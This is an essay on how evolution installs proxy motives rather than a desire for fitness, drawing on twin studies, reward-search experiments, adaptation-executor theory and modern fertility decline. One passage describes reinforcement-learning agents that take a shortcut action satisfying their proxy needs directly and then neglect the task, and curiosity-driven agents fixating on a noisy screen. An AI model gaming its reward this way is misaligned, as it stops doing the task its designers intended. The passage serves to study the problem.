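Miller's evidence refutes the idea that people all start with the same rewards and differ in their values only because of upbringing. Pope did not hold that view. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and he said shard theory was about how they do so. Miller is right that genes affect what people value, and his figures are compatible with Turner's claim about how they do so.

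### Room for goals that no gene encodes

A heritability of 49 per cent doesn't mean that half of a person's values come from genes and half from experience, nor does it measure how far values could change. Twins in a study usually grow up in the same society at the same time, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effects of that society that all its members share.

An optical illusion shows how much a twin study could miss. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. Researchers in the 1960s tested people in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suspected that people learn the illusion by growing up among buildings with square corners. A twin study of American students might find that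 susceptibility to the illusion was highly heritable, but it would not show that some people elsewhere don't experience it.

Learning has even more room to shape what people want, because many goals, such as Byrnes's example "I want to get out of debt", depend on concepts that did not exist when our ancestors' brains evolved. Byrnes also likes the Charles River in Massachusetts. His genes probably contributed by influencing what he finds beautiful, and he thinks a first kiss on the riverbank would have made him like it a little more. He guesses that describing the brain's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. A large gap is likely, because the genome's 750 megabytes are too few to hold a separate entry for every river and neighbour a person might come to love.

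The innate rewards still limit which goals people adopt. On Byrnes's account, an idea becomes attractive when the brain has learned to associate it with something the steering part already treats as good, such as comfort, novelty or being liked. Experience can therefore greatly change what people pursue, but it has less influence over what makes a pursuit appealing. A mathematician may spend thirty years on a conjecture about prime numbers because she is curious and wants her colleagues' respect. Genes helped give her that curiosity and wish for respect, but she had to learn about prime numbers before she could want to prove anything about them.

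## Why selection installs proxies rather than a desire for fitness

The mathematician's curiosity and her wish for respect are proxy motives. Selection favoured them because satisfying them usually raised fitness. A brain whose only desire was for inclusive fitness would do badly, because working out from that desire when to eat, whom to help and when to run away would require information that no animal can get.

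### What an animal would need to know

An animal that judged its choices by their effect on its descendants would learn too slowly. Suppose that 60 per cent of children survive on one diet and 70 per cent on another. A mother would have to raise about 350 children on each diet to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson used this kind of small-sample problem to explain why people care about more than their descendants. If a mother simply enjoys certain nutrients, she learns something from every meal about where to find them.

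A mother can't observe her fitness. She can count her children, but their number depends partly on luck. To calculate her inclusive fitness, she would also have to know how many children her sister would have had without her help, and whether she and her sister have the same father. For almost all of human history nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness, which Hamilton defined in 1964.

A brain could make up for poor feedback if it had enough innate knowledge of the world. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why such knowledge is hard to evolve. A mutation can easily cause a slight change in how much an animal likes carrots. Selection then favours the strength of liking that works best, however complicated the chain of causes from carrots to healthy births. Far more would have to go right for mutations to produce an innate understanding of vitamin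 A and all its effects.

In this model, an animal decides whether to take an option, such as eating food that is dangerous to reach. Its estimate of how much eating would change its chance of surviving to reproduce is δ. Survival is worth 1 to the animal, and the pleasure of eating is worth *y*. It eats when *y* + δ > 0. If its estimates were always right, the best value of *y* would be zero, because it would then eat exactly when eating improved its chance of surviving to reproduce.

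Suppose instead that eating would raise the animal's chance of survival by 3 percentage points, but the animal has never lived through a famine and thinks that eating would lower it by 1 point. It will refuse the food unless the pleasure of eating is worth more than 0.01. If the pleasure were worth much more than that, the animal would risk its life for scraps. The best value of the pleasure, *y*, balances these errors. It depends mainly on close decisions, because a little extra pleasure doesn't change the others. Pleasure is also unnecessary where the animal understands enough about what an activity leads to. For example, an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship.

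The same reasoning may explain temptation, such as why cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine ancestors who could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but could not judge the risk of famine. Such a hunter was probably right when he decided that a trip was too dangerous, but more likely to be wrong when he decided that he could skip the meal in front of him. Selection could then favour a desire that grows stronger when food is within reach. A person may therefore feel torn over a bowl of nuts even if all her genes would benefit from the same choice.

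### Vicarious selectors

The psychologist Donald T. Campbell used the term "vicarious selectors" for internal tests that stand in for natural selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) restates the idea using a bitter, poisonous berry. The poison can remove animals that eat the berry from the population. An animal that spits out anything bitter survives because its sense of taste rejects the berry before the poison can act.

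Campbell thought these tests formed a nested hierarchy, with later, more far-sighted tests supplementing cruder ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns. An animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine walking into it can avoid the bush before feeling any pain. Heylighen traces the hierarchy back to the membranes of the first cells, which let in food and kept out toxins, and forward to learned beliefs and social norms.

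According to Heylighen, the tests never combine into a single score. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) offer a reason in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Many drives keep something within limits, as thirst does with the body's water, and a goal with limits can be impossible to express as a quantity to maximise. Suppose that a day of foraging brings ten units of food and a 2 per cent risk of death, that a day at home brings neither, and that an animal must keep its average daily risk to 1 per cent. It does best by foraging on half the days. No fixed exchange rate between food and risk would make it prefer that plan. It would forage every day if risk counted for little, and never if risk counted for a lot. At the rate in between, it would have no preference.

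Heylighen calls an organism's instinctive values its "internal representation of the fitness demands imposed by natural selection". This is true only in the as-if sense. The animal with the berry detects bitterness, so it will spit out a harmless berry that is bitter. Heylighen accepts that vicarious selectors make mistakes, such as approving a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but expects natural selection to remove organisms that make them systematically. Removing them takes generations, and selection can't correct a mistake that no ancestor could have made.

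### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), the computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto tested whether rewarding a proxy can serve fitness better than rewarding fitness directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Programmers usually reward the program for what they want it to achieve, but this experiment separated the reward from the goal. The researchers defined a fitness score, tried thousands of different rewards, and let simulated animals spend a lifetime learning from each one. They counted a reward as the best if its learners achieved the highest average fitness.

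In one experiment, the animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The team tried 3,240 rewards. The best one penalised the animal by 0.01 for each step it was only hungry and by 0.05 when it was thirsty as well. Every reward that outperformed the best reward based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because animals that found relief from thirst too rewarding did not eat often enough.

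In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The animal had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards made opening a box mildly attractive in itself. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looked like play. When food appeared, they already knew how to reach the boxes and open them. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

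*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, added a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Only one worm is present at a time, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only from the same square, and it has no memory of which corridors it has just checked. The search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, meaning an action the bird had not taken recently in its present position. The best combination gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

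*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) repeated this experiment with longer lives and added a bird that keeps track of where it has looked.

| What the bird finds rewarding | Worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in a life of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 | 60 |
| Eating | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Eating and novelty, in the best combination | 408.7 | 745 |
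| Eating, for a bird that tracks where it has looked | – | 1,153 |

The forgetful bird that wanted only worms ate far fewer of them than a bird that moved at random, because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck.

The fitness-based reward was among the candidates in these searches, so the best reward could hardly do worse. The informative results are how much better it did and what kind of reward it was. The researchers had made novelty available because they expected it to help, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution would produce curiosity unaided.

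The bird in the last row of the table needed no proxy. In a related experiment, birds could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A reward for novelty helped many of them, but not those that could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Proxies therefore compensate for the limits of the minds that have them. Samuelson and Swinkels reach the same conclusion mathematically, finding that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only descendants. People now understand a good deal about reproduction, but their drives evolved in ancestors who did not.

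### When a learner can satisfy the proxy directly

A search can choose a proxy that works well in the conditions it covers but fails elsewhere. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained programs on small puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate reward consisted of four needs, which a program could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The search used two puzzles and 1,560 training runs. One of the rewards it selected also helped on a third puzzle not used in the search. Programs with this reward had an average success rate of 46 per cent over the course of training, against 0.4 per cent for programs rewarded only for solving the puzzle.

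Metoyer then returned to one of the original puzzles and gave new learners an extra action that satisfied all four needs at once, without penalty. Their average success rate was 14 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for learners without the extra action, and only 4 of 20 ended up solving the puzzle reliably, compared with all 20. Learners with no needs averaged 29 per cent, so having the proxy was now worse than not having it. This is probably because, once a learner had reset its needs, picking up a key brought no further relief and nothing drew it towards the door.

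By the end of training, these learners used the reset on about 8 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected from random choice, so they did not behave like addicts. Much of their other behaviour remained aimless. Metoyer tested only one reward in this way, on one puzzle. But the explanation for the failure applies to any such search, because no search can favour resistance to an action that none of its learners could take. Rewards for curiosity have a similar weakness. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell note that these rewards can leave a program fixated on a television screen showing random noise, and they work out conditions under which such harm is bounded.

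People have found ways to change their own needs. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) describes the use of tobacco and cannabis among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. Both drugs had reached them recently. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a twelve-hour supply.

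This is a case of mismatch, which occurs when present conditions differ enough from those in which a trait was selected to change the trait's effect on fitness. Symons points out that an environment is novel in this sense if even one feature that matters to an adaptation is outside that feature's historical range. Both foragers and city-dwellers can therefore suffer from mismatch, although domesticating plants and animals greatly sped up the changes that cause it.

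Mismatch can also alter how a trait develops. The biologist Margie Profet proposed that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo by making women avoid foods that taste or smell of toxins. A few ethnographers have reported societies without pregnancy sickness, and almost all of these societies live mainly on maize. Symons suggests that a shortage of the vitamin niacin in this diet may prevent the sickness from developing. The evidence is thin, but when an adaptation seems to be missing, it is worth checking whether something in the environment has kept it from developing.

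### Adaptation executors and fitness maximisers

Evolutionary social scientists disagree about how closely people's behaviour follows their fitness. From the late 1970s, the biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist William Irons expected it to follow closely, and Irons proposed that evolved tendencies lead people to behave in whatever way maximises their inclusive fitness in their circumstances. Robin Dunbar wrote in 1988 that the variety of human societies might come from applying a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different places. These views did not require genes to fix what people do. In a passage quoted in *The Evolution of Human Behavior*, Alexander hoped that people would learn what their genes "have been up to" and decide how far to go along.

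John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides rejected this approach because they thought it confused a process that favours fitness with a mind that seeks it. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer runs mechanisms that worked in the past, without calculating whether they work now. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argued that when people behave adaptively, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms.

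If behaviour tracks fitness, people should adjust to new conditions in ways that keep their fitness high, whereas if people execute adaptations, they should go on responding to the old cues, whether or not this still helps.

The taste for sugar fits the second prediction. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste buds served fitness directly, someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. People can learn to eat less sugar, but what they learn doesn't make it taste worse. Cosmides called a fast-food restaurant "a little monument to the diet of our ancient ancestors". Symons considers the taste for sugar an adaptation whether or not it is still adaptive, and thinks fast food may even reveal more about appetite than a forager's meals do.

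Adoption is less clear-cut. On Pacific islands where adoption is common, anthropologists have found that adoptive parents are usually relatives of the child. Hamilton's rule predicts this, but the pattern doesn't show that anyone is tracking fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) attribute altruism towards kin to evolved mechanisms, and these could respond to cues of kinship, such as growing up together. Couples who adopt a stranger's baby are harder to explain as fitness maximisers. They aren't related to the baby, so raising it takes time and money without passing on their genes. If they can't have children, adopting does little to reduce their own reproduction, but they could have put the same effort into helping their nieces and nephews. A simpler explanation is that a mechanism makes adults care for any baby they look after.

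Irons reported that richer men among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran had more children, and Efe men with more possessions were more likely to have wives. People who strive for wealth in such societies therefore tend to raise their fitness. They may do this because they are tracking fitness, or because they inherited a desire for goods or status that still works as a proxy there. Cannabis smoking among the Efe helps to tell the two explanations apart. Bailey found that heavy smokers gave up many chances to earn food and goods, and smokers were poorer than other men. If they had been tracking fitness, they should have valued the goods, and the better chance of having a wife, above the cannabis.

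Symons also objects to using reproductive success to identify adaptations at all. Suppose fever evolved to fight infection. The people with the highest fevers might still have the fewest children, because they were the most seriously ill. A trait can also correlate with having more children because a third factor causes both. For the same reason, a correlation between wealth and family size is little evidence of what a rich man wants.

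Austin Hughes, on the other side, thought explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. He had a point, since a researcher can invent an ancestral benefit for almost anything. Symons similarly complained that researchers who expect behaviour to be adaptive will invent hidden benefits when it isn't. Researchers using either approach need to make their predictions in advance. For example, if people are adaptation executors, their taste for sweetness should respond to an artificial sweetener that contains no energy, and it does.

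In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny treats the fitness maximiser as a model, which can be useful without describing what goes on in anyone's head. Anthropologists have used it to show, for example, that seemingly wasteful food taboos may be adaptive. Sterelny suggests that the model suits the small, intimate societies of the Pleistocene better than the large, unequal ones that followed, where the economist's self-interested agent may be a better guide. Tooby and Cosmides could accept that pattern, because proxies should track fitness best where life most resembles the conditions they evolved in. Even if people's behaviour maximised their fitness perfectly, that would not show what they were trying to achieve.

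### Wanting something for itself

Calling a motive a proxy can suggest that people want its object only as a means to something else. Some desires are like that. A woman who works extra shifts only to pay off a debt will stop when the debt is gone. We can test whether someone wants a thing only as a means by removing what it leads to and seeing whether they still want it.

Psychologists ran something close to this test on curiosity. Clark Hull had proposed in the mid-twentieth century that every motive either served a bodily need or had become attractive by association with one. On this view, animals explore only because exploring has previously led to food or safety. The later paper by Singh and colleagues reviews the evidence against this. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to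 look out of a window. The chance to explore kept its appeal without leading to food, whereas a signal that is attractive only because it predicts food loses its appeal when food stops following it. The animals therefore seem to have wanted to explore for its own sake.

Selection probably favoured curiosity because it helped animals find food and escape routes, but for the rat, exploration was an end in itself. Similarly, sex spread the genes of people's ancestors, but a couple using contraception are not having sex to reproduce. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that everything evolution has made rewarding is only a predictor of reproductive success. Sex predicts it more closely than childhood play does, but a person may want either for its own sake.

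A desire can also depend on learning and still be for the thing itself. A father has to learn which child is his, but once he loves her, he doesn't value her as a sign of something better to come.

### Parental love and the genes' goal

Parental love is the hardest case for the view that human goals differ from genetic ones, because raising children is the most direct way people spread their genes. A critic might say that "my daughter's welfare" and "the spread of my genes" describe the same goal, just as "water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O" name the same substance.

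But a parent's goal can differ from the genes' as-if goal, whereas water can't differ from H<sub>2</sub>O. Suppose two families learn that a hospital sent them home with each other's babies five years ago. Parents who wanted only to spread their genes would swap the children back without regret. Parents who love the child they have raised would dread losing her, even if they also longed to know the other one. Or suppose a grown daughter learns she is infertile. She can now add to her parents' inclusive fitness only by helping relatives, but they have no less reason to care whether she is happy.

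Children are also replaceable in terms of fitness. If a couple lost one child and then had two more they would not otherwise have had, with equally good prospects, their fitness would rise by one child's worth. They would still grieve for the first child, and nobody who understood parental love would tell them they were better off.

The critic could reply that parents' love may depend on a child's prospects. Parents in many societies have abandoned or killed newborns, and some may have done so when another child would have endangered the children they already had. If parents' love rose and fell with each child's expected contribution to fitness, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike, it would be much harder to say that their goal differed from their genes' goal. The evidence doesn't show such close tracking. Sterelny mentions the preference for sons in East Asia, which led to infanticide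 and persisted even where women were scarce. Where women are scarce, the average daughter has more children than the average son, so preferring girls would on average have given parents more grandchildren.

Selection helps explain why parents love their children, and this love has usually spread the parents' genes. But the reason a desire evolved is different from what the person wants. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child wants the fever to come down, and he would want the same if the child were adopted.

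## Falling birth rates as a test

Parental love spreads genes only if people become parents, and people in much of the world now have fewer children than at any earlier time on record. The richest and safest societies in history raise some of the fewest children, though we would expect them to raise the most if behaviour served the as-if goal of the genes.

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at every age, she had children at the rate that women of that age do now. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, a little over two because some children die before they can become parents. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries were already below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global Population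 to Peak This Century*. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity as a whole is probably below replacement in 2026, which no war or pandemic had ever caused.

The fertility rate in the United States has reached a record low of 1.6 (Chamie, 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*). The European Union's was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its records began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*). In 2025, the rate was 1.26 in Canada (Alberga, 2026, *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low*) and 1.14 in Japan, where it fell for the tenth year in a row (Xinhua, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87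 in a decade. Singapore's government has committed almost 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in a single financial year (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

### The demographic transition

Societies had many births and many early deaths before they modernised. Modernisation usually lowers deaths first, so the population grows quickly, and births fall later. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. It began in parts of Europe about two hundred years ago and has since reached societies with almost every religion, language and type of economy.

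*Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (Itao, 2026) analyzes data from 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Until about 1950, the number of births per thousand people multiplied by life expectancy stayed roughly constant. If a country's life expectancy doubled from 30 to 60, for example, its birth rate would halve from 50 per thousand to about 25. Since 1950, the birth rate has fallen much faster as life expectancy has risen, halving with every 12 years or so of added life expectancy. Under the older pattern, a country with a life expectancy of 60 would have had to reach 120 to halve its birth rate.

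Natural selection can favour small families, so they are not a puzzle in themselves. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. If every child in a family lowered each child's chance of growing up by 10 percentage points, a couple with eight children would raise 1.6 of them to adulthood on average, the same as a couple with two. A couple with five would raise 2.5, so selection would favour stopping there. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and how well those children survived and reproduced.

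Births fell even though food, money and medicine made large families easier to raise. In many earlier societies, such as the Yomut Turkmen, richer men had more children. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modernising and modern societies do not use their advantages to have more children. Liu and Lummaa (2013) date evolutionary biologists' interest in the subject to his observation.

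### Explanations for small families

In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) sorts a dozen evolutionary explanations by whether they concern how low fertility starts, spreads or lasts. The main explanations differ on what changed to lower fertility and on whether having few children maximises fitness under present conditions.

| Explanation | What changed | Does having few children maximise fitness now? |
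|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Contraception separated sex from reproduction | No |
| Investment in children | Employers began to reward long schooling | No |
| Status competition | More people competed for positions that leave less room for a family | No |
| Loss of relatives' influence | People came to spend more of their time with non-relatives | No |
| Copying of prestigious people | Successful people with small families became widely visible | No |
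| Long-term success of the lineage | Families could pass on wealth and status that help later generations reproduce | Yes |

The mismatch explanation follows from the idea that people are adaptation executors. Effective contraceptives now let people satisfy their desire for sex without having babies, and two hundred years is too short for selection to have caught up. This explanation is surely partly right, but Colleran gives reasons to think it is incomplete. Withdrawal, which needs no technology, played a critical part in many fertility declines, and every population has probably tried to control its births somehow. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't. Contraceptives make it easy to have the number of children one wants, but that doesn't explain why people came to want so few.

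The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that parents have an evolved tendency to balance the number of their children against how well equipped each one is. Forager children need skills and strength, but beyond a certain point more teaching makes little difference. In a modern labour market, another year of education may always seem worth paying for. Itao uses a model with the same trade-off. Suppose parents have 140 units to spend. Keeping a child who lives for 70 years takes 70 units, and without schooling the child produces 70. Twenty years of education take another 70 units and triple what the child produces in each of the remaining 50 years. The parents can have two unschooled children who produce 140 units in total, or one educated child who produces 150. They will have one child if they care about their children's total output, but would have two if they cared only about the number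 of their offspring.

The parents Kaplan describes are pursuing a proxy for fitness. Wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and have families of their own, so striving for them on their children's behalf raised parents' fitness. Now nearly all children survive, and few people are too poor to reproduce.

People also pursue status for themselves. The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd suggested in 1984 that a person can be a cultural parent, someone whose values others adopt, as well as a biological one. Far fewer people can become chief executives than can become parents. If reaching such a position takes the years in which a person might have raised children, those who reach it will tend to have small families.

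The psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues suppose that people give their relatives slightly more encouragement to have children than they give others, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In a village full of kin, even a weak bias like this can sustain a norm of large families. When people move away for school and work, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm can weaken over several generations. *Family and Fertility*, an analysis of a long-running survey of British households, found that mothers with more help and encouragement from relatives were more likely to have a second child. This fits the theory, although practical help with a baby could produce the same result without any change in norms. Colleran adds that relatives' effects on fertility vary a great deal and that kin often have conflicting interests in how many children a woman has.

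### How a norm can spread while its followers have fewer children

Genes pass only from parents to children, but people learn beliefs, skills and norms from their parents, teachers, other older adults and peers. This passing on by learning is called cultural inheritance. People tend to copy those who are successful or admired, which usually saves them from having to find out for themselves what works. They may copy an admired person's family size along with the habits that brought success.

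A norm can therefore spread even though its followers leave fewer children. Suppose 10 per cent of adults follow a small-family norm and couples share a norm. Couples who follow it have 1.6 children on average, and other couples have 2.4. Each child first adopts its parents' norm. Each child of large-family parents then picks an adult at random as a model and, if that adult follows the small-family norm, switches to it with probability *s*.

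Among 1,000 adults, the 100 followers have 80 children and the other 900 have 1,080. If nobody switches, followers make up 80 of the 1,160 children, or 6.9 per cent, so the norm is dying out. If *s* is 0.8, one in ten of the 1,080 children picks a follower as a model, and 80 per cent of those switch. That adds about 86 followers and raises the norm's share to 14.3 per cent.

| Chance of switching, *s* | Followers after one generation | Followers after five generations | Children per couple after five generations |
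|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 1.4% | 2.39 |
| 0.2 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 2.36 |
| 0.8 | 14.3% | 51.8% | 1.99 |

However common the norm already is, it spreads whenever *s* is greater than one third, which is also the proportion by which followers' families are smaller than other people's. In general, if followers have a fraction *d* fewer children, the norm spreads when *s* > *d*, meaning that it gains more followers through copying than it loses through their smaller families. In the bottom row, average fertility drops below two children per couple within five generations, even though couples with large families have 50% more children than the others in each generation. If admired people follow the norm more often than most people do, as in the prestige explanation, children will choose followers as models more often and the norm can spread with a lower *s*.

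Colleran describes a model by Jeremy Kendal, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman in which a preference for contraception passes between peers, and does so more easily where average education is high. The preference can spread even against strong natural selection, provided that peers influence one another a lot and people feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. In a later model of linked populations, people can pick up small-family norms from better-educated neighbouring groups, so fertility begins to fall at lower and lower levels of education. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report a similar recent pattern, with the fall concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women, but they think that none of the commonly cited mechanisms accounts for it. They conjecture that modern life in general has made it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

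The models also suggest that fertility should stay high in groups that have little social contact with low-fertility people. The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who include the Amish, often have large families. They live among low-fertility neighbours and adopt some of their technology, but have little social contact with them.

The main weakness of the copying models is that they usually assume that high-status people have fewer children. They can show how a small-family norm spreads, but explaining why admired people had small families in the first place requires something like Kaplan's account or competition for status. Copying is also hard to distinguish from people responding separately to the same conditions. If everyone in a village has two children, they may be imitating the schoolteacher, or they may all face the same school fees. Researchers have found clearer signs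 of social influence in populations late in the transition than in those early in it, as we would expect if costs start the decline and copying then carries it further.

### Four generations of Swedes

Some biologists have argued that small families are a good long-term strategy for passing on genes. Parents with one or two children can make those children rich and well connected, and so might eventually have more grandchildren and great-grandchildren than if they had raised a large, poor family. Testing this requires records of several generations.

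Goodman, Koupil and Lawson had such records for their 2012 paper, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They followed about 14,000 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. They then compared people by how many children their parents had, adjusting for the parents' social position, the mother's age and marital status, and the child's birth weight.

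Growing up in a small family was a social advantage. People whose parents had one or two children got school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people whose parents had seven or more, and their adult family income was 0.21 standard deviations higher. The gap in university entry, converted to the same scale, was 0.96. The benefit was largest in families already high in social position, perhaps because only they could pay for extras such as private tuition. Some of the advantage persisted among the cohort's grandchildren, but it did not lead to more offspring in any generation. The table gives the unadjusted averages.

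| | Entered university: small family of origin | Entered university: large family of origin | Children each: small family of origin | Children each: large family of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People born 1915–1929 | 14.8% | 4.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Their children | 37.0% | 27.9% | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Their grandchildren, by 2009 | 41.4% | 37.8% | 0.60 | 0.78 |

A family of origin counts as small if the parents of the person born in 1915–1929 had one or two children, and as large if they had seven or more. Many of the grandchildren were still young in 2009, so their figures are incomplete. People from large families also tended to have their first child earlier, so their descendants were further through their childbearing years.

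At these averages, a couple with two children could expect about three grandchildren, and a couple with seven between eleven and twelve. Children from large families were somewhat less likely to survive to 16 (87 per cent, against 90 per cent), but the averages already account for this.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the cohort. For every living descendant, they multiplied the expected number of future children by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with family size across the whole range, whereas it would have levelled off or fallen if a moderate number of children were best. The number of children a person had correlated with their estimated fitness at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. People in the cohort had an average of 1.7 children, far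 below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

In the first generation, people from professional and managerial homes had 1.85 children on average, compared with 1.62 for those from unskilled workers' homes, mostly because men from poorer homes were more often childless. This advantage had disappeared by the next generation.

The study covers one region of Sweden, a country with a generous welfare state. It also compares families that differed in many ways, so part of the gap in education may have causes other than family size. The period it covers is a more serious limit for the question about fitness. Some theorists think that small, wealthy families gain their advantage in rare disasters, when poorer lines die out. Sweden had no famine or war on its soil between 1915 and 2009, so the study cannot rule this out. But Colleran reports that when researchers modelled such crises,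 they found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding families with few children left more descendants. She also knew of no evidence from any population that low-fertility families eventually turn their advantage into more descendants.

Other data agree with the Swedish result. Smaller studies of American men and German doctors found no reproductive advantage for the children of small families, though they followed only one generation of offspring. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022), which used a much larger British sample, found no trade-off between the number of children people's parents had and the number of grandchildren. People with more siblings had slightly more children themselves. The contrast with the old Finnish registers suggests that modern conditions removed a disadvantage of large families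 that had once made restraint worthwhile.

### Which genes selection favours now

If people who want large families have more children, and those children inherit whatever made their parents want large families, birth rates should eventually recover. Whether they will recover soon depends on how strongly selection is acting on human fertility and on which genes it favours.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui studied 409,629 British people of European ancestry. For each person, they calculated 33 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or years of education. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, and measured how this ratio rose or fell with each score. The result is the selection term of the Price equation, with the polygenic score as the trait.

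With the sample weighted to resemble the wider population, 23 of the 33 scores were under statistically significant selection. People whose scores predict more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were small. Average scores in the sample changed by about a twentieth of a standard deviation between people born at the start and end of a thirty-year period, and part of that change could reflect emigration or who volunteered for the study.

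The researchers explain the pattern by the earnings people lose when they look after children. A person whose wage doubles can afford more children, but each year spent looking after them costs twice as much in lost pay. If the lost pay has the stronger effect, genetic variants that help people earn more will become rarer. Selection was strongest among people with low incomes and those without a partner, for whom we would expect lost earnings to matter most. When the researchers compared women who had their first child at the same age, the direction of selection reversed for 18 of the 33 scores. Selection seems to work partly through when women start a family and partly, in the opposite direction, through how many children they then have.

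So alleles are spreading today because of how they interact with British schools and wages, and they might do badly elsewhere. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 who scored higher on the army's cognitive tests had more children, whereas a study in Iceland found a negative relationship.

*Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* (Gao, 2024) describes genetic studies of hundreds of thousands of people that found dozens of places in the genome directly associated with how many children people have. One is the *FADS* region, which selection also favoured thousands of years ago. Its genes affect how the body processes certain fats, which has no obvious connection to wanting a family. Traits closely tied to fitness are also expected to have low heritability, which makes the variants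 hard to find and slows the response to selection. The studies detect mostly common variants and leave out people who died before they could have children.

### Whether selection will bring large families back

A rough calculation shows how fast a recovery could be. Suppose that people in some country have 1.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. People with large families contribute more of the next generation, so the average child has a parent with 2.5 children, 0.9 more than the average adult. In the British data, the correlation between parents' and children's relative family size was 0.1. If that held everywhere and the standard deviation stayed the same, each generation would average about 0.09 more children than the last, a tenth of the 0.9. A rise from 1.6 to 2.1 would take about six generations, or more than 150 years. If the correlation were twice as high, the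 rise would take about three generations.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of genes, because children resemble their parents in family size partly through upbringing. It also assumes nothing else changes. The world's fertility rate fell by more than one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, and Singapore's fell by 0.37 in the last ten years. Culture and economic conditions can therefore undo several generations of selection in a decade or two.

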